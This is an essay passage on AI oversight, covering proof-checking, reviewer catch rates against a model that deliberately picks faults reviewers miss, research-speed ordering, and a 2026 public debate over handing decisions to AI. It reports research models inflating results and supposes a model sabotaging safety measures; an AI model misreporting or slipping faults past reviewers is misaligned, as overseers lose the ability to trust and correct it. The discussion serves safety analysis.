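Checking is a way out of the circle for some kinds of work. Anyone can run a proof through Lean without trusting its author, and developers could use such proofs to secure the software that confines an AI system. If one model produces a question that supposedly makes another misbehave, people can ask the question and see whether it does. A claim that no such question exists is much harder to check. There is also no formal statement of "this system wants what people want" for Lean to check, so researchers would have to judge experiments and arguments. AI models doing research have already proved unreliable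 at that kind of work. In Owen and Bye's tests, models that had run out of ideas reported inflated results.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 changes to a company's safety measures, 50 of them faulty, and reviewers catch 90% of the faulty ones. Five get through, which may be tolerable if the faults are accidental. A model trying to weaken the safety measures would choose faults that reviewers tend to miss, so the 90% rate would no longer be a reliable estimate of how many they catch. Developers can add other models as reviewers, including a weaker one that they understand well. This makes an undetected fault less likely, though the weaker model may not follow the stronger one's work.

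Another difficulty is that speeding up all research equally doesn't change which problem is solved first. If alignment needs ten more years of human research and superintelligence needs five, and AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes one year and superintelligence takes six months. Superintelligence still arrives first. To change the order, AI has to speed up alignment more than other research. Companies could make that happen by assigning more of their AI systems to alignment or by slowing their other research, but more intelligent AI doesn't guarantee that they will do either.

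### Completing a task and governing

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should eventually leave to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both publicly supported keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, though as competitors they had something to gain from the comparison.

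Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, and AI that governs society. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

Gawdat takes the view that Amodei disowned. In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he predicted 12 to 15 years of misery, starting in 2027, because people will use AI to do more harm to one another. He thinks a complete handover to AI will then be "our salvation", because he sees human stupidity as the real problem. His fear of misuse is reasonable, but his remedy depends on superintelligence being benevolent. If it isn't, people may be unable to take back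 power.

Amodei's distinction is clear in his own example of a driverless car. The car makes life-critical decisions every second, but the passenger chooses the destination and elected governments make the traffic laws. The distinction is less clear for a system that directs all the traffic in a city. Suppose the system can save 100,000 drivers a minute each by sending them past the homes of 500 people. Doing so would complete its task of reducing travel time, but the system would also be deciding that the drivers' time matters more than the residents' peace and quiet. A city council could keep that decision for itself by limiting traffic on each street, and the residents could vote the council out.

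People can also lose this control without deciding to give it up. If the town builds its dam, it might sensibly let an AI system open and close the gates, because it can respond to storms faster than any official. The council would still set the safe water level and could take back the controls. But if the system worked well for 20 years and the town stopped training engineers, the council could still legally overrule the system but would have no one who could tell when it should.
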